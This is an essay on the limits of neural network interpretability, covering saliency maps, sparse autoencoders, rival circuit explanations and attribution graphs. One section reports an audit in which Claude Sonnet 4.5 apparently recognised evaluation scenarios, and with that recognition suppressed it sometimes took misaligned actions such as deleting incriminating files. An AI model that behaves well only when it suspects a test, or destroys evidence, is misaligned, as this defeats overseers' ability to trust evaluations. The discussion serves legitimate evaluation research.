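One of Boge's own examples shows that researchers can sometimes find out what a network has learned without looking inside it. Particle physicists trained networks to detect a hypothetical new particle in simulated data, then removed the information about one physical quantity at a time. In one version, the network could no longer detect the particle once they had removed the information about its mass. In another, it kept some of its ability until they also removed a quantity related to the angles at which other particles flew off. An instrumentalist should be able to accept this method because it tests only the network's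 behaviour, but it depended on the physicists knowing which quantities to remove.

Beisbart comes to a related conclusion about ordinary networks. To understand why something happened, a scientist needs a roughly correct explanation that she has good reason to accept, does accept, and can draw conclusions from. Even if a network contains such an explanation, she typically doesn't know that it does, so she can neither accept it nor use it. One set of networks forecast the weather almost as well as a leading conventional model, although their builders used almost no knowledge of meteorology. An instrumentalist can agree with all of this, since she never claimed that a forecast explains a storm. Boge's and Beisbart's arguments challenge the expectation that networks will provide scientific understanding by themselves, but they don't affect a hospital that only wants accurate labels.

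### Intellectual debt

In 2019 Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, introduced the term *intellectual debt* for the problem that builds up when people get answers first and leave the explanations for later. He accepts that medicine has long worked this way, but he worries about the debt accumulating. If pharmacologists don't know how two drugs work, they can find out only by trial whether it is safe to take both. A doctor who knows that both drugs thin the blood can predict the danger without a trial. For drugs that nobody can explain, the number of pairs to test grows from 45 for ten drugs to 499,500 for 1,000, and combinations of three or more add to that.

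Something similar can happen when programs respond to one another. Zittrain tells of two booksellers whose prices for a book on the genetics of flies rose day after day in 2011. One seller always charged 99.83% of the other's price, and the other always charged 127.059% of the first one's. Each round multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.27

so they rose more than tenfold every ten rounds. The cheapest copy eventually cost $1.7 million. Each rule made sense by itself: the first seller wanted to undercut the competition, and the second probably had no copy and planned to buy the first seller's if an order came in.

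However, anyone who compared the booksellers' rules could have predicted the result with a pocket calculator, so the story is better evidence that systems in general can interact badly than that unexplained ones do. It is still relevant to networks, because nobody could do the same calculation for two networks without knowing their rules. Testing each network separately would not reveal the problem, because it arises only when both are running.

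Zittrain's debt metaphor leaves open whether people should rely on systems they cannot yet explain. Doing so is often sensible, and patients who took lithium were better off than if their doctors had waited to learn how it works. But a borrower needs some prospect of repaying, which here means finding the explanation later. If the pessimists are right that no usable explanation of a large network exists, that will never happen, and people will discover each bad interaction only when it occurs.

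### Trials and changing conditions

London's comparison with drugs works only if later use resembles the trial. Human bodies change slowly, so a drug that worked for 5,000 patients this year should work for similar patients next year. London points out that even in medicine, patients in a clinic often differ from those in trials. An AI system can face much larger changes, because its users think of new tasks, companies connect it to new software, and some people search for inputs that make it fail.

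Robbins describes a program that beat dermatologists at recognising malignant moles but performed poorly on patients with dark skin. He treats this as a question of accuracy in different settings, not of explanation, and he is right that tests on a wider range of patients would have revealed it. But skin colour is an obvious thing to vary in a test, and many changes in how people use a general-purpose model are harder to anticipate.

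If a system behaves properly in all of *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. That limit is about 3% for 100 trials and 0.1% for 3,000. But the rule assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations the system will meet, so much depends on the choice of tests. Language models present a further difficulty that drugs do not, because the text of a test can contain signs that it is a test, and the model's behaviour may depend on them.

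### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

In 2025, Anthropic tested a new language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, before releasing it. Anthropic's safety report, the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, describes 100 invented scenarios in which the model worked for an organisation and could do wrong for its own benefit, for example by deleting evidence before an inspection. Researchers call such actions misaligned, meaning that they go against what the developers want. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, took misaligned actions in about 11% of the scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took none. However, more than 80% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers also mentioned that the situation looked like a test.

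The researchers wanted to know how much of the good behaviour depended on this recognition. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the final model with an earlier stage of its training, and found that features for fake or suspicious content had become more active on the test scenarios. They chose 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent recognising a test. Ten were features from the autoencoder, and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one that called a scenario fictional and one that called it real. They then subtracted one direction at a time while the model ran, the reverse of adding an honesty direction to make a model more truthful.

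They repeated this with two other sets of tests:

| Test | Answers that mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, normal model | Misaligned actions, recognition suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios | Over 80% | 0 | Up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0 | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

On the invented scenarios, suppressing any of the directions made the model mention tests less often. The most effective direction gave the 8–9% figure, and most of the others gave between 1% and 5%, or none. When the researchers subtracted ten random features at the same strength, the model took no misaligned actions, so not every disturbance of this size corrupts it. In one scenario, the normal model refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test. With one of the directions suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files.

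A larger number of similar tests would not have solved the problem. If a model had an 8% chance of misbehaving in each of 100 independent trials, the chance of a clean record would be

0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00024

or about 1 in 4,000. So if 8% is anywhere near the rate at which the model would misbehave when it did not recognise a test, the clean record was not bad luck in a small sample. The scenarios were unlike the situations they stood for, and another thousand of them would probably have given the same false reassurance.

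*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, attributes the drop to 0% to the model's recognising the tests, and concludes that the tests were measuring that recognition instead of alignment. Anthropic claims only that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. The evidence favours this weaker claim. In the financial-crime scenarios, the model seldom mentioned a test and never misbehaved, even with its recognition suppressed. In the sabotage scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved more than 40% of the time, so a few percent is still a large improvement. The blogger thezvi adds in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model also improved in situations it had no way to distinguish from ordinary use.

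The 8% is also not the model's true rate of misbehaviour, because the researchers adjusted the strength of the suppression to get the largest effect they could without making the output incoherent. Suppression may also have damaged the model's reasoning, since the model deleted the files without writing anything about whether it should, which is unusual. Anthropic could not rule out that some directions partly represented good behaviour itself, although it thought this unlikely. It remains unknown how often the normal model would do such things in a real company.

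Even so, someone who had looked only at the scores would have thought the model safer than the evidence warranted. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the same model, could not rule out that its low rates of deception were partly due to its being aware of the test. An instrumentalist can reply that the problem first showed in the model's outputs. The model wrote that the scenarios looked like tests, so anyone who read its answers could see that the score was unreliable. She can also call for more realistic tests, as Anthropic does.

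Realistic tests may not be enough for long. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's report on another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which says the company chose not to publish full results from a similar set of tests because the model recognised them so often. Anthropic found that the later Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activations could largely distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on its behaviour had been modest so far. If a future model stopped mentioning tests, its outputs alone would not show whether it had also stopped recognising them.

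The audit gives equally little support to the idea that safety requires a full explanation. Anthropic's researchers did not understand the mechanism behind the effect, and note that it need not involve deliberate deception, since recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. In an earlier version of the model, the features they identified only weakly predicted which runs would go wrong. Google DeepMind concludes that partial understanding was enough, and observes that the most effective direction came from a single pair of prompts, despite researchers' efforts on sparse autoencoders. Partial understanding was enough to show that a score of zero was too good to trust, which is a more limited task than predicting what the model would do in use.

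In drug trials, researchers keep patients from knowing whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, because the patients' expectations could affect the results. Suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested serves much the same purpose. It improves a measurement of performance, so an instrumentalist has good reason to want it, but it requires access to the model's activations and some idea of what they represent.

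## Whether the explanations found are true of the network

Anthropic's researchers could not rule out that some of the directions they subtracted from Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly represented good behaviour rather than recognition of a test. Every after-the-fact explanation is open to this kind of doubt, because it may fit every example people have checked and still misdescribe what the network does. An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it describes the network's workings correctly, and nobody can judge that from how plausible it sounds.

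### Saliency maps

Many explanations of image networks are saliency maps, which mark the pixels that supposedly mattered most to the answer. If the map of a chest X-ray is bright over one patch of lung, a radiologist may conclude that the network based its label on that patch. The basic method uses the gradient, which measures how much the network's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Other methods alter the gradient, often to get a cleaner picture.

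Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether these maps depend on the network at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, redrawing the map after each step. Random weights contain nothing the network learned, so a map that explains what it learned should change. The plain gradient maps did change. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the ReLU units, gave nearly the same map however many layers the team had randomised.

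Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise each image's label, and it does no better than guessing on new images. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If an explanation stays the same after the shuffling, it never explained how a scan relates to the right diagnosis. The guided backpropagation maps did change in this test, but they still highlighted parts of the image that a viewer would find plausible.

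The maps are convincing partly because they trace outlines. An edge detector, a simple program that needs no training, produces very similar pictures. Some methods also multiply the gradient by the pixel's own value, which tends to reproduce the object whatever the network has learned. Take four pixels from a picture of a handwritten digit, two from the background with the value 0 and two from the pen stroke with the value 1:

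| | Background | Background | Stroke | Stroke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, trained network | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Gradient × pixel | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Gradient, random network | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.7 |
| Gradient × pixel | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.7 |

Someone who looks only at the size of the products sees the pen stroke both times, because the products for the background are always zero. Adebayo and colleagues found the same effect in a large image network. After they randomised several blocks of layers, a bird was still visible in these maps, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer correlated with the original.

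*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the outcome of the test depends on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a map has little else to highlight. When pictures contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that one and gave a visibly different map for a random network. So the method can reflect what a network has learned. This is of limited help to a radiologist, who usually doesn't know which part of a scan the map should highlight.

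Before these tests, researchers often chose saliency methods by how good their maps looked. Randomisation has since become a common check. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists it among the ways to evaluate a method, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps from the network it proposes.

### A unit with three meanings

A common way to find out what a unit represents is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for something they share. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how this can go wrong in BERT, an early language model from Google. They began with unit 221 in the last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, the unit responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most to those that opened with a date and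 described an event. In novels, the top sentences included several about someone taking an object out of a pocket or a case. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have a clear answer and no reason to doubt it.

The team then repeated the exercise with about 625,000 sentences from four collections. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern, without knowing whether a set contained the most activating sentences or a random sample.

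| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Most activating for a single unit | 25 | 80% |
| Most activating for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sample | 29 | 14% |

The middle row is the most damaging because the top sentences for random directions looked as meaningful as those for real units. A random direction is an arbitrary mixture of all the units, so there is no reason to expect it to represent anything. On average, the annotators found 2.5 different patterns for the same unit across the four collections.

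Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion largely to geometry. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region. The sentences farthest out in any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours with something in common. Similarly, the ten northernmost houses in a town may all have the same architect because they stand on the same street, but that doesn't make "north" mean that architect. In another collection, the sentences farthest out in the same direction are likely to have something else in common.

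Some directions did seem to have a more consistent meaning. For example, the word "quick" became steadily rarer in the Quora questions as the activation of unit 275 increased. The method can therefore suggest what a unit does, but the suggestion needs to be confirmed with other data. Bolukbasi and colleagues advised researchers to use several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) follows this advice by drawing its examples for each unit from at least two parts of a mixed collection, but it acknowledges that the illusion could still occur.

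### Readable features in untrained networks

Because of superposition, researchers now often use a sparse autoencoder instead of examining single units. This second network learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A dictionary can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to describe, so a language model writes the descriptions. Researchers then test the descriptions, in one version by giving a language model passages with certain words marked and having it predict, from the description alone, whether the marks show where the feature was active.

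A good score in this test seems to show that the researchers have found something real in the network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether networks that have learned nothing would also score well. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to about 7 billion weights. For each size, they used the trained model, the model before training, and copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of a similar size. As a control, they also gave the trained model fresh random numbers each time a word appeared, instead of the word's usual numbers.

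In the largest model, the scores for the random networks overlapped with those for the trained one, while the control did little better than guessing. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models. This fits an earlier finding by Trenton Bricken and colleagues that such scores separated trained from random networks with a single layer.

The control helps to explain the result. A random network still starts from the same numbers every time it processes "Tuesday", so some pattern in its later layers will regularly accompany that word. A feature described as "responds to Tuesday" would then get a high score, and the description would be true. But it would be wrong to conclude that training had produced the feature, or that the network used it for anything.

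Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured whether each feature responded to one word or to many. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In random networks they stayed tied to one word or a few. The paper was first titled "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites it that way. The later title is fairer, because the experiment undermines the scores but leaves open how much the autoencoders find in trained models. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely test their methods on random networks too. Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used a related control, subtracting random features, and measured the effect on behaviour, which is better evidence than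 a readable description.

### Many explanations of one network

Even an explanation that passes every test may have rivals that pass too. A slightly larger version of the sorting network from the first section shows how this happens. Its three middle units and its output are

a₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
a₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
a₃ = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)
y = 0.5 − 0.5a₁ + 1.5a₂ + 0.5a₃

| Object | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | y |
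|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cylinder | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red box | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue cylinder | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue box | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a researcher wants to describe each unit as a logic gate that is either on or off. a₂ is on for "red and cylindrical" and a₃ is on for "neither", but a₁ takes three values, so she has to choose where "on" begins. The unit means "red or cylindrical" if she chooses 1 and "red and cylindrical" if she chooses 2. Both readings fit every row, because a₂ and a₃ already determine the label between them. Only the "or" reading works in the original network, which had no a₃, because the "and" reading would make a red box and a blue box identical inside the network, although they get different labels.

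Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such rivals in networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example has two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each. It computes "exclusive or", the sorting task with the labels reversed.

They first listed every possible circuit in the network and kept the 85 that gave the right answers on their own. For each circuit they looked for logic gates that fitted the activations, as in the example above, and found about 536 combinations on average, making 45,543 explanations in all. They also started from an algorithm and looked for units that might carry it out. To test these, they copied activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the output changed as it should under the algorithm. They tried only two algorithms but found 159 ways to locate them in the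 network that passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. No network had exactly one explanation by the first method, and fewer than 2% did by the second.

These results matter because researchers usually stop when they find an explanation that passes the tests. Another team may find a different explanation that also passes, and the tests give no basis for choosing between them. The argument over rival algorithms for modular addition shows how long such disagreements can last. They matter most in practice when someone wants to change a network. An engineer who plans to remove a harmful behaviour by editing the units responsible needs to know which units those are, and these explanations disagree about that.

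One reply is that several descriptions can be true together. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, which refer to different quantities but give the same predictions. In the sorting network, a₁ is at least 1 exactly when the object is red or cylindrical, and it is 2 exactly when the object is both. These two readings conflict only if each is taken as a full account of what the unit does. Some of the thousands of explanations that Méloux and colleagues count are probably harmless alternatives of this kind. But the reply doesn't help the engineer, because the behaviour can't depend only on one set of units and also only on a different set.

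Another reply is that stricter tests will eliminate the rival explanations, and in the sorting network they do. If we copy a₁ from a run on the red box into a run on the blue box, its value rises from 0 to 1. Under the "and" reading, the unit is off in both cases, so the output should not change, but it falls from 1 to 0.5. If we copy a₁ from a run on the red cylinder into a run on the red box, its value rises from 1 to 2. Under the "or" reading, the output should not change, but it falls from 0 to −0.5. Both readings fail, and the unit is better described as a counter.

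However, the 159 explanations had already passed a test of this type. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter test, in which an explanation must account for every state of the network and justify whatever it leaves out. They do not show that only one explanation would pass, and in their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one.

Networks trained on up to four tasks at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Language models perform far more tasks than that, so the counts from tiny networks may exaggerate the problem. But the last few layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 circuits that passed. Nobody has counted the competing explanations in a language model, so it is too early to say that size solves the problem or makes it worse.

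### Trials with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct explanation of how a trained language model works, but researchers can learn how far to trust a method by trying it on a system they already understand.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) did this with the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and other early home computers. Engineers understand this chip at every level, from single transistors to the registers that hold numbers and the unit that adds them. Jonas and Kording simulated all 3,510 transistors while the chip started up three video games, then analysed the results with standard methods from neuroscience.

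Removing each transistor in turn made no difference for 1,565 of them, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Removing some of the remaining 385 stopped only one game, so a researcher might announce the discovery of a "Donkey Kong transistor". That explanation would be false, even though the game does fail without the transistor. These transistors do small general jobs, such as part of an addition, which happened to matter for one game and not for the other two.

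Other methods did no better. A few transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though none had any direct connection with brightness. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps its running results, but for one game it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. A method for summarising the activity of all the transistors identified the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These are real parts of the design, but identifying them explains little about how the chip processes information.

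Interpretability researchers also remove components to see what stops working, so the warning about the Donkey Kong transistor applies to them directly, even though the study is old and its methods came from research on brains, where scientists mostly have to watch rather than intervene. Jonas and Kording thought the removals would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of running a whole game. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied was close to this, since it only did addition, and that may be one reason their deletions were so much easier to interpret.

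In 2025, Marks and colleagues planted a goal in a language model and had teams who did not know the goal look for it. Amodei cites this exercise as evidence of progress, and by his account several teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

The two trials had opposite outcomes, but success meant very different things in each. A team in the auditing exercise could succeed by naming the model's goal, which might take one sentence, while Jonas and Kording wanted to recover the organisation of a whole chip. A team could also name the goal correctly without knowing how the weights produced it. The exercise is therefore better evidence that investigators can find a specific fault in a language model, while the chip study is a better guide to how far to trust a claim to have found a mechanism. The auditing teams also knew there was something to find, an advantage that may not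 carry over to ordinary use.

### Rationalisation and idealisation

Some explanations come from a simpler model that imitates the network, not from the network itself. LIME, a popular method, explains a single decision by fitting a weighted sum to the network's behaviour on similar inputs.

For the red cylinder in the sorting task, such a sum might be −1 + x₁ + x₂. It gives the right label for the red cylinder and for the two objects that differ from it in one respect, the red box and the blue cylinder. The explanation would be that redness and roundness both count in favour of the label 1. But the sum gives −1 for the blue box, while the network gives 1. Neither redness nor roundness generally counts in favour of the label 1 in the network, and anyone who used the explanation to predict the label of a blue box would get it wrong.

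Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, discusses what he calls the rationalisation objection to these methods. The simpler model works in a completely different way from the network and sometimes gives different answers, so critics conclude that it provides a story about the decision rather than a real explanation. A model's own account of its reasoning is open to the same objection.

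Fleisher replies that scientists also use models that misrepresent their subject. A physicist who calculates where a thrown stone will land may ignore air resistance, and her calculation still explains why the stone lands where it does. He argues that idealised models can likewise give real understanding of networks, even if they don't work in a similar way to the network or match its outputs perfectly.

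This is a good answer to the claim that a simpler model can *never* explain a network, but it leaves open whether any particular one does. The physicist knows what she has left out and roughly when it matters, so she wouldn't use the same calculation for a feather. In the sorting task we can see that the simple model fails on the blue box, but only because the whole task fits in a table of four rows. An engineer whose network reads scans has to run tests to find where the simple model stops being accurate.

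*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) accepts this condition. Oh argues that approximate explanations can support scientific knowledge if researchers state their limits and check them by experiment. He excludes methods that do no better than assigning importance at random, and notes that Bilodeau and colleagues found this to be true of many popular methods.

Oh also compares networks with human experts. Studies of where experts direct their attention suggest that their explanations are often reconstructions, and people trust the experts anyway because their judgements have proved reliable. But reliable judgements give no reason to believe the explanations. Applied to a network, the argument supports instrumentalism. Oh argues more convincingly that an unfaithful explanation can still suggest a hypothesis about the world. A map that misrepresents how a network detects tumours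 might prompt a doctor to look at a kind of tissue that turns out to matter, and she could confirm this without the network.

### The evidence an explanation should supply

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of mechanistic interpretability, complain that researchers often report selected examples, omit simple comparisons and favour explanations that persuade over ones that are faithful. They propose judging every explanation in five respects:

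| Respect | Question | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match real effects? | Replace a component's activation and compare the change with its score |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover? | Count the inputs on which the components have a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that should not matter? | Repeat the analysis with new random seeds and reworded inputs |
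| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | Remove them, then remove everything else |
| Human interpretability | Can people use the explanation? | See whether it helps them predict new outputs |

Such an assessment would have revealed the earlier failures. If a saliency map stays the same for two networks that respond to different pixels, its scores cannot match the pixels' real effects in both. The explanation of unit 221 would have failed a stability test that included a second collection of text. Barez and colleagues also ask for comparisons with baselines such as random directions, which would have exposed the problem in BERT even with a single collection.

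Causal validity has three measures, which compare performance before and after an intervention:

necessity = 1 − (performance without the components ÷ normal performance)
sufficiency = performance with only the components ÷ normal performance
specificity = effect on the target behaviour ÷ total effect on all behaviours tested

Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of questions correctly, 18% without a certain circuit, and 63% with only that circuit. The circuit's necessity is 1 − 18/90 = 0.8, and its sufficiency is 63/90 = 0.7. Removing the circuit lowers the score on these questions by 72 points. If it also lowers the score on an unrelated task by 8 points, the circuit's specificity is 72/(72 + 8) = 0.9.

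No single measure is enough, as the Donkey Kong transistor shows. The game never starts without it, so its necessity is 1. The other two games are unaffected, so its specificity is also 1. By those two measures it would be a perfect explanation, but its sufficiency is 0 because one transistor cannot run a game. Barez and colleagues also recommend removing the same number of random components for comparison. On this chip, removing any one of 1,560 of the 3,510 transistors (44%) stops every game, so high necessity is common. The specificity of 1 depends on having tested only three games. A fourth that needed the same transistor would lower it to ½.

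Barez and colleagues acknowledge that other measures are possible, that their thresholds for success lack a theoretical basis, and that a full assessment may take too many resources for large studies. The framework also scores each explanation separately, so two incompatible explanations could both score well. Researchers can decide between them with an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results. If an engineer thinks a network detects tumours by their ragged edges, and a colleague suspects that it responds to a mark left by one hospital's scanner, they need scans of ragged tumours without the mark, and scans with the mark but no tumour. More scans with both features will not help, because both explanations predict the same result for them.

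## How much of a large language model has been explained

An explanation of a network can be correct and still cover very little of it. A correct account of how a language model adds two-digit numbers doesn't explain how it translates, writes software or refuses requests. Researchers often express coverage as a percentage, but their percentages measure different things.

Some researchers measure how much of the variation in a model's activations a set of features reproduces. Others replace the original activations with the reproduction and measure how much of the model's performance remains. Neither figure is the share of the model's behaviours that a person can now predict, which is closer to what most people mean by understanding a model. A high score on one measure does not guarantee a high score on another.

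### How a sparse autoencoder works

Because of superposition, researchers have to separate a model's features before they can list them, usually with a sparse autoencoder. It takes the activations at one layer, *x*, and computes how active each feature in its dictionary is:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x − tᵢ)

Here wᵢ · x is a weighted sum of the activations and tᵢ is a threshold, which most features fail to reach. Each feature also has a direction dᵢ, a list of numbers as long as *x*. The autoencoder rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions of the few active features:

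x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Training adjusts the weights, thresholds and directions to make the following loss small, with every direction kept at length 1:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first part penalises inaccurate copies. The second penalises the use of features, and the developer chooses λ to set how much that matters.

Suppose a layer has two units, with activations of 1.4 and 1.7, and the dictionary has three features, each with a threshold of 0.2. For simplicity, let each feature's weights equal its direction.

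| Feature | Direction | Weighted sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text is about cars | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| The text is sarcastic | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.1 | 0 |
| The text is in French | (−1, 0) | −1.4 | 0 |

The copy is 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which differs from the original by (0.2, 0.1). The squared error is 0.05, and with λ = 0.4 the loss is 0.05 + 0.4 × 2.0 = 0.85. Activations of 2.2 for cars and 0.1 for sarcasm would copy the original exactly, but the loss would be 0.4 × 2.3 = 0.92. The penalty makes the description shorter but less accurate.

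The squared size of the original activations is 4.85, so the error is about 1% of that. By this measure the explanation is almost complete, but it leaves out the sarcasm. If a later layer uses the sarcasm to tell a joke from a request, the model will behave differently without it. In a real model, the error can also contain features too rare to be included in the dictionary and any structure that a sum of a few directions cannot express.

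### What the copy loses

Researchers measure how much the error matters by running the model on the copy. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2024 with an autoencoder of 16 million features, trained on one layer of GPT-4. With the copy in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its computation. If we use the exponent of about 0.05 that many scaling studies report, that 90% cut in computation is equivalent to a rise of roughly 12% in prediction loss (10^0.05 ≈ 1.12).

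Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried a more practical test and published the negative results in March 2025. The team wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the detector's training data. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the original activations, was almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar requests. Detectors built from a few autoencoder features could match it on familiar requests but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. A probe trained on the autoencoder's copy of the activations also did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar requests, which suggests that the copy had lost information about harmful intent. These results contributed to the team's later change of research strategy.

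The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because the team already knew what it wanted to detect and had labelled examples. An autoencoder needs no labels, so it can draw attention to something nobody thought to look for, as it did in Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But if a dictionary loses part of a concept as important as harmful intent, it is a poor basis for claiming that a model contains nothing else of concern.

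### A replacement model and a graph

Even a perfect list of features would not explain how one feature leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traced those connections using a transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder. A transcoder reads the input to a layer of ordinary units and predicts the output, so its features replace the layer's computation. In the paper's version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. Otherwise the same feature might reappear in many layers, and a researcher would have to follow a long chain of near-copies.

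Replacing the ordinary units with these features gives a *replacement model*, which keeps the original's attention heads. The researchers built one for a small 18-layer research model and another for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024.

| Largest version | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 10 million | 30 million |
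| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The features for the 18-layer model reproduce most of its activity, but the replacement model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The test was demanding because it left out prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. Still, small errors accumulate across layers, and if each of the 17 replaced layers had an independent 4% chance of making a mistake that changed the answer, the two models would agree only about half the time (0.96¹⁷ ≈ 0.5).

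To explain one particular answer, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement for that prompt. At every layer, they add back the difference between its output and the original's as *error nodes*, which nobody can interpret. They also hold the attention patterns at their original values. The corrected model gives exactly the original answer, but the corrections guarantee this match, so it is no evidence that the two models work the same way.

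The researchers then draw an *attribution graph* of the computation. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the possible next tokens. An arrow between two nodes has the strength

strength = activation of the source × weight from source to target

and the total input to a feature is the sum of the arrows that reach it. Take the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". If a "Texas" feature had an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it would contribute 1.5 to that feature's input.

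A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes those with little influence on the answer. The pruned graph typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour. The researchers group features that have similar roles and label the groups by hand.

The graph describes only the replacement model, so the last step is to intervene in the original model and see whether it responds as the graph predicts. In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) suppressed the "Texas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and activated "California" features instead. The model completed the sentence with "Sacramento". This is good evidence of an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin, although the graph also contained arrows leading directly from one to the other. Researchers from five organisations, including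 Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Addition is a convenient test because researchers can check a feature on every case. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active. For 36 + 59, the graph had two main kinds of path.

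One path led from features for the approximate size of the numbers to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and then to a feature for sums near 92. The other led from features for the last digits to a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9, and then to a feature for sums that end in 5. The two results together determine the answer. For example, 95 is the only number from 88 to 97 that ends in 5.

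The intermediate features, which work like entries in an addition table, have a mathematical explanation. Before its threshold, a feature at this stage is a number that depends on the first input plus a number that depends on the second. Writing *g* for that total,

*g*(1, 4) + *g*(2, 3) = *g*(1, 3) + *g*(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four numbers. If a feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one total on the right must be positive too. The feature would then also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No feature can therefore recognise "the sum is 5" in a single step, and the model needs something in between.

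The interventions mostly agreed with the graph. When the researchers reversed the features for the final 6, the model's output was 98. The tens digit was still right, and the last digit was the one 9 + 9 would give. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for the final 9 should give 92, from 6 + 6, but the output was 91. The separation between size and last digit is well supported, but the graph did not predict exactly how the last digit would go wrong.

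Lindsey and colleagues also found the feature for 6 + 9 active in text that contained no written sum, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the model's prediction to 1998. An explanation that also works in such a different case is much more valuable than one that covers a single sum.

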